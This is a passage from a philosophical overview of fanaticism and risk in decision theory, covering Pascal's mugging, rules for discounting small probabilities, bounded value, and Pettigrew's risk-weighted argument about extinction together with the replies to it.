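| Plan C, here | N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with plan B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with plan C | 1,000 + N | 0 | 0 |

Plan C is 500 times as likely to create lives here, and N can be as large as we like. But when we also count the lives in a galaxy we can't affect, plan B has a 50.1% chance of 1,000 lives in total and plan C has a 50% chance of more. So the timid theory implies that plan C isn't better, purely because of the lives in that other galaxy.

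Wilkinson reaches a similar result using uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone denies that a one-in-a-million chance of creating 10¹² happy lives is better than creating one happy life for certain, and accepts that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome doesn't change which option is better. Suppose also that their credences about the past's value follow a Cauchy distribution so wide that there is only a 50% chance that the value lies between −1 million and +1 million happy lives.

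The long shot does more than the sure life to raise the chance that the total value of history will be at least zero. The sure life lifts the total to zero or above only if the past falls short of zero by no more than one life, which has a probability of about 0.32 in a million. The long shot does so if it succeeds and the past was negative but no worse than −10¹², which has a probability of about 0.5 in a million. The same is true of every other level of value. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the rule that an option is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. This rule is much less controversial than expected value.

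So the person must prefer the long shot if they are uncertain enough about ancient Egypt, although they wouldn't prefer it if they knew exactly what happened there. Wilkinson allows that we may know too much about Egypt for our uncertainty to be this wide. But he cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the shape needed, at least when the long shot's chance is one in a billion or better. If Tarsney is right, people who reject fanaticism will often have to take long shots anyway.

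Wilkinson's last argument concerns uncertainty about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists understand less well than Egypt. Suppose that many years of research would reveal exactly how good life there was. Whatever the researchers found, the value of the past would no longer be uncertain, and an opponent of fanaticism would conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure life. Yet before the research, they must think the long shot is better, even though they already know that learning more would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

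### Russell's reply

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that a better option stays better when we add the same uncertain events elsewhere to both options. Russell (2021) shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Suppose gamble W creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on (the St. Petersburg game). Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities, but each possible prize is one life smaller, so W is better than both. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

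Russell then links the gambles with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. This doesn't change the probabilities for X or Y.

| | Heads, W = 2 | Heads, W = 4 | Tails, W = 2 | Tails, W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
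| W twice | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so they can't be worse. Fanatics who count lives this way and accept stochastic dominance must therefore also let distant events affect which option is better. Beckstead and Thomas say that they object only to dramatic violations of separability, and that modest ones may be acceptable. Their argument still works if separability applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell doubts that anything justifies this restriction, because the idea that events we can't affect are irrelevant supports separability for all gambles.

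A bigger problem with the Indus Valley argument is that its premises contradict each other, so it can't establish fanaticism. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell shows that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism. If fanaticism is true, some gambles are better than every prize they could pay. Take two such gambles, the second with slightly better prizes. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But suppose we learn only what the second gamble paid. Whatever it paid, that prize is no better than the first gamble, so by the principle the second gamble isn't better.

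Russell thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them, so he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson (2023) answers in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the Egypt argument can be defended against this kind of objection. Even so, Russell's results remove much of the advantage Wilkinson claimed for fanaticism, because fanatics also have to let distant events matter and sometimes go against what they know they would conclude later.

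Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues against the opposing view from weaker assumptions. Suppose an anti-fanatic thinks that making every possible outcome better by one life always justifies shifting 0.1 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, however much worse the second is. At first, an outcome worth 0 is certain. Each step moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from it to an outcome worth −2,000 and adds one life to both outcomes. By the anti-fanatic's rule, every step is an improvement. But after 1,000 steps, the worse outcome is certain and the added lives have raised its value only to −1,000, so the supposed improvements have together made things worse.

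To avoid this result, the anti-fanatic must make an exception somewhere, deny that outcomes can always be better or worse, or accept that a series of improvements can end somewhere worse than it began. Tarsney recognizes that a positive case for fanaticism needs more contentious premises and even then supports only a weak version.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The same reasoning applies to harms. Negative fanaticism is the thesis that, for any loss and any probability, however tiny, there is a greater loss so bad that suffering the first loss for certain is better than taking that chance of the greater one. Russell gives an everyday example of accepting a sure loss to avoid an unlikely one. Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party because there is a small chance that she has COVID-19 and would infect her grandfather.

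The thousand-step argument also applies to bad outcomes. It starts with one life of agony for certain, and each step multiplies the number of such lives by ten and cuts the probability by 1%. If every step makes things worse, a 0.004% chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives of agony is worse than one for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think this argument is even harder to resist than the one about benefits, because additional bad lives don't seem to matter less as their number grows.

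A theory can be fanatical about harms without being fanatical about benefits. Russell considers one that gives n happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. Each happy life adds less than the one before, and the total can never rise above 0, so the theory isn't fanatical about benefits. But if we extend the formula to unhappy lives by making n negative, each unhappy life makes the total twice as negative. One unhappy life for certain has a utility of −2. A one-in-a-million chance of 20 unhappy lives, and otherwise nobody, has an expected utility of about −2.05, which is worse. Russell proves more generally that at least one form of fanaticism must be true, given stochastic dominance, the principle that a fixed background makes no difference, and a few further assumptions.

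Many acts, including preventing extinction, raise the chances of both enormous good and enormous harm. Suppose that a good future is worth +10³⁰ lives, a bad one −10³⁰ and extinction 0, and that a donation would lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵. The donation's expected value is 2 × 10¹⁴ lives if a surviving humanity has a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a bad one, and −2 × 10¹⁴ lives if those chances are reversed.

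Saving 1,000 people for certain could change the decision only if the chance of a good future were within half a trillionth of 50%. So fanaticism makes the stakes enormous but doesn't settle whether we should increase or reduce the chance of survival.

The result also changes if only one side has a limit. Suppose no future can be worth more than +10¹² lives, but a bad one can still be worth −10³⁰. With a 60% chance of a good future, the donation's expected benefit is at most 0.0006 lives, while its expected harm is 4 × 10¹⁴ lives. Someone with these values would save the thousand people, even if they were 99.9% sure that a surviving humanity would have a good future.

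## Rules for setting small probabilities aside

Most people would refuse to pay a stranger who promised them an astronomical reward, even if they couldn't fault his arithmetic. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a man named Pascal who maximises expected value and thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. An unarmed mugger asks for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magic powers and can repay him in extra happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep his promise at only one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). The expected return is 100 happy days for the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over his wallet.

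The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging". In his original version, described on the EA Forum page of the same name, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The stakes are finite, so the problem doesn't come from infinite values.

One reply to Pascal's mugger is that bigger promises are less credible. Pascal uses it early in the story, when the mugger offers to return 2,000 times his money, and Baumann (2009) observes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to it. But the reply works only if credibility falls faster than the reward grows. If a promise is ten times as large and one-fifth as credible, its expected value doubles. Few muggers have 20,000 livres, but someone who could create 10¹⁸ days of life by magic could perhaps create 10¹⁹, so the larger promise may be hardly less credible.

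Another reply is that keeping the wallet might also lead to some vast reward, so the two possibilities cancel out. This works only if they are almost perfectly balanced. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, paying is worthwhile if it makes the reward more likely by just over one in 10¹⁸.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines a worse bargain, in which Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity every fifty years. Heads would create a vast number of happy planets, and tails would mean fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. The chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is unimaginably small, but the prize is so large that accepting still has the higher expected value. People who maximise expected value therefore accept every time, and almost certainly suffer for a billion years. Kosonen uses this case against the argument that maximising expected value is the best policy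 in the long run, because refusing would almost certainly turn out better.

### A mugger and a moonshot

We can refuse the mugger without rejecting every long shot. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two requests for his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the mugger but accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would do the same.

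No rule based only on probability and value can explain this. Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event in the world as he understands it, whereas a successful spell would show that he had badly misunderstood the world. He first considers letting people ignore any possibility that would greatly change their picture of the world, but this fails when they are unsure which picture is right. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to each of two theories of physics, and switching on a device in their garage would destroy the world if the first theory were true. The disaster is outlandish by the standards of the second theory, but it would still be mad to switch the device on.

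Kaczmarek therefore lets people ignore a possibility only if they give very little total credence to the models of the world in which it occurs. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly distinguishes low objective chances, such as a lottery win, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Rounding down only the low credences would exclude the mugger's magic but keep the snow.

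This is a good explanation of why the mugger seems so much easier to dismiss, but it doesn't eliminate fanaticism. The chance of getting 333 heads in a row is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, yet such a run fits everything we believe about coins. Kaczmarek thinks our understanding of the world also limits what any one person could deliver, so a mugger must eventually promise something outlandish. That limit is much looser if the prize is humanity's whole future. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

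### Ignoring everything below a threshold

A simpler rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility when they face the mugger or the St. Petersburg game are very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. He named the rule Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714.

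Suppose the threshold is one in a million. The mugger's offer then has no value, but neither do some things that plainly matter. Passengers on a sinking ship might have a 10% chance of rescue, made up of a million slightly different ways help could arrive, each with a probability of one in ten million. If we treat rescue as one possibility, it counts in full, but if we list the ways separately, each is below the threshold and the passengers should act as if nobody could save them.

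In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) gives a similar example in which a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. With two million equally likely results, the average prize is almost $1 million, but the probability of each result is below the threshold. Using the ignored results to break ties would let someone play for free, but they still wouldn't pay a cent.

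*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. This fixes both examples, but it requires a rule for how much to combine. If the groups are too narrow, the passengers still have no hope. If they are too wide, the mugger's reward might fall into a group such as "something wonderful and unexpected happens", which could be likely enough to count.

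Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with rounding small probabilities down to zero. Suppose a factory has a one-in-two-million chance of exploding. Someone who does this sees no benefit in making an explosion a thousand times less likely, and doesn't care whether it would kill ten people or a million. They would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that pays $1 million if the factory explodes, although the ticket's expected value is 50 cents.

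The rule also fails when many people act together. Suppose each of 100,000 donors can lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in ten million, so that together they can lower it by one percentage point. If each donor ignores effects below one in a million, nobody gives and the risk does not change.

One solution, which Kosonen examines as "collective difference-making", is to judge what all the donors achieve together. But it is hard to decide who belongs to the group. If 100 billion people each met a different mugger, and each mugger independently had a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one was genuine would be about one in 100,000. That is above the threshold, so judging these people as a group could require all 100 billion to pay.

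### Ignoring the best and worst outcomes

Tail discounting avoids many of these problems. It ranks a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores those at each end up to a small total probability, such as 0.01%, and takes the expected value of the rest. The ignored outcomes can still be used to break ties between prospects.

On the sinking ship, every way of being rescued is better than drowning, so the rescues together make up the best 10% of outcomes. Removing the top 0.01% of outcomes hardly matters, however finely we divide the rescues. In Pruss's game, removing the same share from both ends leaves the average unchanged. The mugger's reward lies entirely within the part removed, so Pascal does not hand over his wallet.

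Tail discounting usually counts the donors' contributions too. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the line between catastrophe and safety is far from either end of the ordering, and each donor moves it by a probability of one in ten million. But if the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome and has a probability of 0.005%, tail discounting ignores it completely.

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that this wouldn't lead us to ignore extinction, because extinction isn't at either end of the range from worst to best outcomes. Some outcomes are worse than extinction and others are better, and both kinds are likely enough to matter.

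However, tail discounting can change the sign of the future's expected value. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future has a 0.005% chance of being worth −1,000,000 and is otherwise worth +10. The expected value of survival is about −40, but removing the worst 0.01% of outcomes makes it +10. Under this rule, someone who fears a very unlikely future of extreme suffering would have to ignore it. Beckstead and Thomas find such rules especially hard to defend for harms, because near the threshold they favour making a terrible outcome vastly worse over making it very slightly more likely.

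For benefits, the rule still permits some extreme gambles. With a threshold of 10 in a million, an 11-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize is better than any given sure benefit. Yet a 9-in-a-million chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than an 11-in-a-million chance of creating one. Beckstead and Thomas see no threshold that would exclude only the objectionable long shots, though they mention that a vague one might help.

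People who discount small probabilities can also lose money through a series of trades. Suppose someone who ignores the top and bottom 0.01% prefers a 0.02% chance of saving a trillion people to saving one person for certain. Now suppose they will face this choice only if they win a lottery with a one-in-four chance of success. Before the lottery, the chance of saving the trillion is only 0.005%, which they ignore, so they would pay a little to commit to saving the one person instead. If they win, they would pay again to switch back. Whether or not they win, they have paid without changing the outcome. Kosonen regards such cases as a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

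### Putting a limit on value

We could limit how much any outcome can be worth instead of ignoring small probabilities. For example, a future with n happy lives could have a value of n/(n + 10¹²), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

| Future lives | Value |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.999 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.999999 |

If value is capped at 1, a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of saving any number of lives is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶. Saving one life for certain adds about 10⁻¹² if few others will ever live, so the mugger can't make his offer the better choice by promising more lives. Limiting both how good and how bad outcomes can be also guarantees that every gamble has an expected value, which the Pasadena game lacks without such limits.

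The drawback is that enormous gains count for very little near the limit. In the table, going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ lives adds about as much value as the first billion lives. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options that depend on a fair coin toss. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the first option is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

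Limits on value can also make unlikely scenarios more important. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was good, the world's total value is already near the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If there was a conspiracy, the total is further from the limit, so helping even a few people adds much more. An act that helps a few people only if there was a conspiracy may therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if there wasn't.

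Tarsney points out that extinction can create the same pattern. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity survives and has 10¹⁸ future lives, and a 10% chance that it soon dies out. With the formula above, saving one life for certain is worth about 10⁻¹³, nearly all of it from the extinction case. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth about 10⁻⁷, as much as saving a million lives for certain. Without a limit, it would be worth as much as saving 100 billion lives. Even with the limit, the formula favours this tiny reduction in risk over saving hundreds of thousands of people.

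Kosonen also objects that, when an outcome's value depends on total welfare, a limit can favour options that are worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose we could give a trillion people a welfare of 1 each for certain, or toss a coin that would give each of them 2.2 on heads and 0 on tails. If we judge each person's prospects by expected welfare, the toss is better for everyone, at 1.1 each. But applying the formula to total welfare gives 0.5 for the sure option and about 0.34 for the toss, so it ranks the sure option higher even though that option is worse for everyone.

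A limit on how bad an outcome can be is harder to accept than a limit on how good one can be, because extra miserable lives don't seem to matter less as their number grows.

### Tarsney's argument

Tarsney objects that, under anti-fanaticism, a series of supposed improvements can end in a loss. This objection also applies to some of these rules. In its general form, anti-fanaticism implies that some sure improvement to every outcome is always better than a small enough shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better that outcome is.

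Suppose that 25% counts as a small probability, the sure improvement is one extra life, and there are four equally likely states of the world. The problem then appears in four steps, in which the numbers are lives saved.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

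Each plan changes the one before it by saving one more life in every state but losing five lives in one state. The anti-fanatic must think each change is an improvement, so B is better than A, C than B, D than C, and E than D. But A is certain to save five people, and E is certain to save only four. With a million states instead of four, each loss would have only a one-in-a-million probability, and the result would be the same.

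Tarsney thinks the easiest premise to deny is that preferences shouldn't be cyclical, though he still finds that premise very plausible. Someone who ignored only shifts in probability below one in 10¹⁵ would have no cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so they would be hard to exploit in practice.

Limited value and tail discounting avoid the cycle only because they aren't anti-fanatical in general. Both can limit how much we should give up for a one-in-a-million chance of success, but under either, a tiny shift in probability between likely outcomes can still outweigh a large sure benefit. If the risk of extinction is 50%, tail discounting treats a tiny reduction in that risk much as ordinary expected value does.

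Tarsney describes a rule that satisfies general anti-fanaticism. It compares two options' outcomes at each percentile and ranks higher the option that does better at nearly all of them, however badly it does at the rest. This rule produces the cycle from A to E. Another response is to say that improvements stop counting in choices under risk once the world is good enough, perhaps at a trillion long and happy lives. Tarsney finds this implausible because saving a life would still make such a world better.

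Tarsney himself suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked. Someone might start with only a preference for A over E, and then treat each choice as a commitment. After trading A for B, B for C and C for D, they are committed to ranking D at least as high as A. Since A is better than E, they refuse to trade D for E. This avoids a certain loss, but leaves them with a 75% chance of saving three people when they could have saved five for certain. Tarsney accepts that this may be unreasonable, but he doesn't think it is clearly irrational.

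### Small chances and small differences

A small chance of reaching a goal is different from a small chance that one person's action decides whether it is reached. A lone inventor might have a one-in-a-million chance of curing a disease. A voter in a close election may have the same chance of deciding the result, but their candidate might have a 50% chance of winning whether or not they vote.

Tarsney illustrates the difference with two choices. In the first, we can gain 1 for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 2 million. In the second, we already have a chance of just under 50% of gaining 2 million, and we can either add 1 to every outcome or raise that chance by one in a million. In both choices, the expected value of the second option is higher by 1. But in the second choice every outcome has a probability near 50%, so a rule that ignores outcomes below a probability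 threshold excludes nothing.

Tarsney thinks efforts against catastrophe are almost always of the second kind. Humanity has a substantial chance of dying out and a substantial chance of surviving whether or not a particular donor acts, and a well-chosen donation moves a little probability from one outcome to the other. Tarsney argues that people should care about how things turn out. The donation may look like a bet on a tiny chance because they think instead about the difference they make. He adds the complication that if history is extremely sensitive to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

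People who find the first choice fanatical can't reject such efforts merely because success is improbable, since the donors' shared goal may be quite likely to succeed. But Tarsney expects them to find the second choice fanatical too, and the distinction doesn't prove that small differences deserve their full expected value.

Some efforts do depend on small chances. The positronium research in Dyson's Wager has almost no chance of success, no matter how many people fund it. Work to prevent extinction can also depend on tiny credences when most of its estimated value comes from scenarios such as a Milky Way full of digital minds.

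Dropping those scenarios lowers the estimate but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero. Kosonen considers it conservative to suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. That would save, in expectation, 80,000 of the eight billion people alive now, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If humanity can expect 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives, as in Thorstad's example with a 20% risk of extinction every century, the cost per future life is $2,500. With 10¹⁴ future lives, it is $1. These figures don't depend on space settlement or digital minds, but the two for future lives count as benefits only if those lives are good on balance.

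## Risk aversion and the value of survival

Unlike rounding down small probabilities, risk aversion also changes how much likely outcomes count in a choice. A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. They can therefore believe that humanity's survival is good in expectation and still prefer extinction.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the leading theory of such choices, called risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains how it works. We start with the value of the worst possible outcome. For each better outcome, we add the improvement over the one just below it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best are worth u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and pₖ is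 the probability of getting at least uₖ, the total is

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the total is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, because squaring reduces the weight of every improvement that isn't certain.

Suppose that survival brings +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is −10 + 0.7 × 20, or +4. If we square the probability of the good outcome to reflect risk aversion, the value of survival is −10 + 0.49 × 20, or −0.2, so extinction is slightly better. With this weighting, survival is better only if the chance of the good future is above about 71%, compared with 50% under expected value.

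Unlike asymmetric views, this theory can count happiness and suffering equally, because the weights matter only when the outcome is uncertain.

Its best support comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. People choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D. The outcome of each gamble depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
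|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Expected utility theory rules out holding both preferences, because tickets 1 to 89 pay the same within each pair, and on the other eleven tickets A matches C and B matches D. Buchak's theory allows both. If someone values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2, squared weights give B a value of 1 and A about 0.99, but C a value of 0.02 and D only about 0.012.

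### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies Buchak's theory to the whole future. He adopts the total view and imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction and improve future lives, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column of the table shows each future's weight if r(p) = p^1.5, which represents less risk aversion than squaring p.

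| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | +10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | +10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew supposes that a donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and that the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is then a much better choice by expected value. A donation to it adds, in expectation, about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

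The risk-averse weights reverse this. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight. A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the total by about 9 million, and one to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. The exponent of 1.5 represents only moderate risk aversion. Someone this risk-averse would rather see 36 new species of bird for certain than take a 50% chance of seeing 100.

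So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of a climber who leads seven others, all roped together. She must decide whether to try for the summit, at the risk of a fall that would badly injure them all. Everyone agrees about the probabilities and how good or bad each outcome would be, but three of the eight are risk-averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though most of the group want to go on.

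Pettigrew infers that when our choices could harm other people, we should use a combination of their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Buchak thinks that unless we know someone's attitude, we should choose for them as if they were as risk-averse as is reasonable. Pettigrew finds this too strict, because we would have to choose as if someone were very cautious even if the chance of that were one in a million. But since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he thinks his weaker principle may still require even a bold donor to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

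In the version published in *The Monist* (2024), Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism. He thinks its conclusions must be wrong but can't say where the argument fails, and he doesn't recommend hastening extinction.

### Whether the weights are right

Someone who thinks rational people maximise expected utility can reject the argument. Pettigrew used to defend this view, as did the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who added that Buchak's theory deprives people of a useful way to simplify their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that neither shows that risk-averse choices are irrational. The Allais preferences make it hard to dismiss risk aversion altogether, but Pettigrew's result holds only if people are risk-averse enough. In his model, the Happy Future Fund remains the better choice for any exponent below about 1.4.

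The verdict can also depend on how good the happy future is. Art, science and philosophy might make it better than its pleasures alone, without making the miserable future any worse. With an exponent of 1.5, tripling the happy future's value is enough to make the Happy Future Fund better, but with an exponent of 1.6, even multiplying that value by eight isn't enough.

### Whether morality requires caution

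In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a more natural explanation of the intuition that the climber should turn back: she has a duty not to expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They don't claim that this duty exists, only that it fits popular intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does. The duty also fits the intuition that a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might be very cautious.

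Deferring to future people's attitudes is harder still, because our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child:

- A child born now has an equal chance of a very happy life and a very unhappy one, and will grow up cautious.
- A different child, born ten years later, is certain to have a fairly good life and will grow up to love risk.

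If the parent has the cautious child, that child's attitude favours having waited for the safe life. If the parent waits, the bold child's attitude favours having taken the gamble, so whatever the parent does, they should have done the opposite. Pettigrew's principle gives a clear answer if everyone who might exist would be cautious enough to refuse the gamble, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this holds for every population humanity might have.

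Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk even when it is certain who will exist. He splits the Allais gambles between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the usual preferences.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Plan E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
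| Plan F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Plan F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer plan F. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans produce the same winnings for different people, so total welfare is the same. Pettigrew applies a shared risk function to total welfare, which makes the plans equally good. Mogensen thinks that anyone who wants to respect Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes should choose F. To do so, we would have to calculate the risk-weighted value of each person's own prospects before adding those values together.

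That method fails when it is uncertain who will exist, because a person has no level of welfare in a future without them. We could instead calculate each person's prospects assuming that their population exists, but Mogensen shows that this can make a gamble count as worse merely because it might add someone with a good life. He also argues that a duty to respect people's attitudes can't come from a theory on which only good outcomes matter, which is the kind of theory Pettigrew set out to test.

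Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the whole decision. Morality and the evidence may settle the values and probabilities, but if several risk functions are reasonable, we need a fair way to choose among them. Mogensen replies that Afryea and Beom-seok could still reasonably complain if we chose E when both of them wanted F. His objection makes it doubtful that a bold donor must adopt other people's caution, but it doesn't affect the version of the argument for donors who are cautious themselves.

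### How likely the happy future is

Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the probability of extinction, and over a wide range of assumptions about how much a donation changes that probability. The result is much more sensitive to the probability of the happy future. With an exponent of 1.5, raising that probability from 1 in 100,000 to just over 2 in 100,000 makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice, if the probability of the miserable future stays the same. With an exponent of 2, it would have to rise to about 30 in 100,000.

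Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of two, and probably not even to within a factor of thirty. Moderate risk aversion can favour extinction in the model, but the model gives little reason to think that it does so in reality.

### What the alternatives are

A risk-averse person who fears a miserable future can also try to improve it. In the example with a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −10, suppose we can move ten percentage points of probability away from the bad future. Shifting them to extinction raises the risk-weighted value from −0.2 to +1.3, while shifting them to the good future raises it to +2.8. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the second change is better whatever our attitude to risk.

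Extinction could still be the better aim if it were much easier to achieve, but they doubt that it is. Humanity wouldn't die out voluntarily unless almost everyone refused to have children. Other means, such as war, would cause great suffering and could make a miserable future more likely if anyone survived.

Even in theory, someone who prefers certain extinction to certain survival need not want a slightly higher risk of extinction. The table adds a chance of extinction to the same example and keeps the probability of a good future, given survival, at 70%.

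| Chance of extinction | Expected value | Value with squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.0 | −0.20 |
| 20% | +3.2 | −1.09 |
| 50% | +2.0 | −1.55 |
| 80% | +0.8 | −0.97 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With squared weights, certain extinction is the best option in the table, but a 20% risk of extinction is worse than none. Extinction ranks between the good future and the bad one, and adding it as a possibility takes more weight from the good future than from the bad one. So if the risk is 20% and can fall only slightly, a person with these weights should want it to fall, even though they would choose certain extinction if they could. A small increase in the risk is an improvement only when the risk is already above about 48%. Pettigrew avoids this problem because he calculates the effect of a small change directly.

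The same feature of the theory weakens the case for leaving the decision to wiser descendants. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that civilisations on Earth and another planet will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a technology that might let it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Waiting in order to prevent both is worse than dying out now, even though squared weights make each planet's future a gamble that isn't worth taking. If a utopia is worth +100 and a dystopia −100, dying out now has a value of −2, while waiting and then dying out has a value of −15.5, because the technology has only a 50% chance of working and adds another middling outcome.

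Risk aversion can also strengthen the case against extinction. Suppose survival is certain to be worth +10, so extinction, at 0, is the worst outcome. Lowering the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% then adds 0.10 to the expected value but 0.16 to the value with squared weights. Pettigrew writes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) that Buchak has used her theory to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over improving people's health today, which should in turn take priority over making a wonderful long-term future more likely.

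### Bad outcomes and making no difference

Pettigrew and Buchak apply the weights to how the world turns out. People who are averse to making no difference instead apply them to the change their own act brings about, so they dislike acts that will probably achieve nothing. The next example compares two donations with the same expected benefit.

| | World goes badly (10%) | World goes well (90%) |
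|---|---|---|
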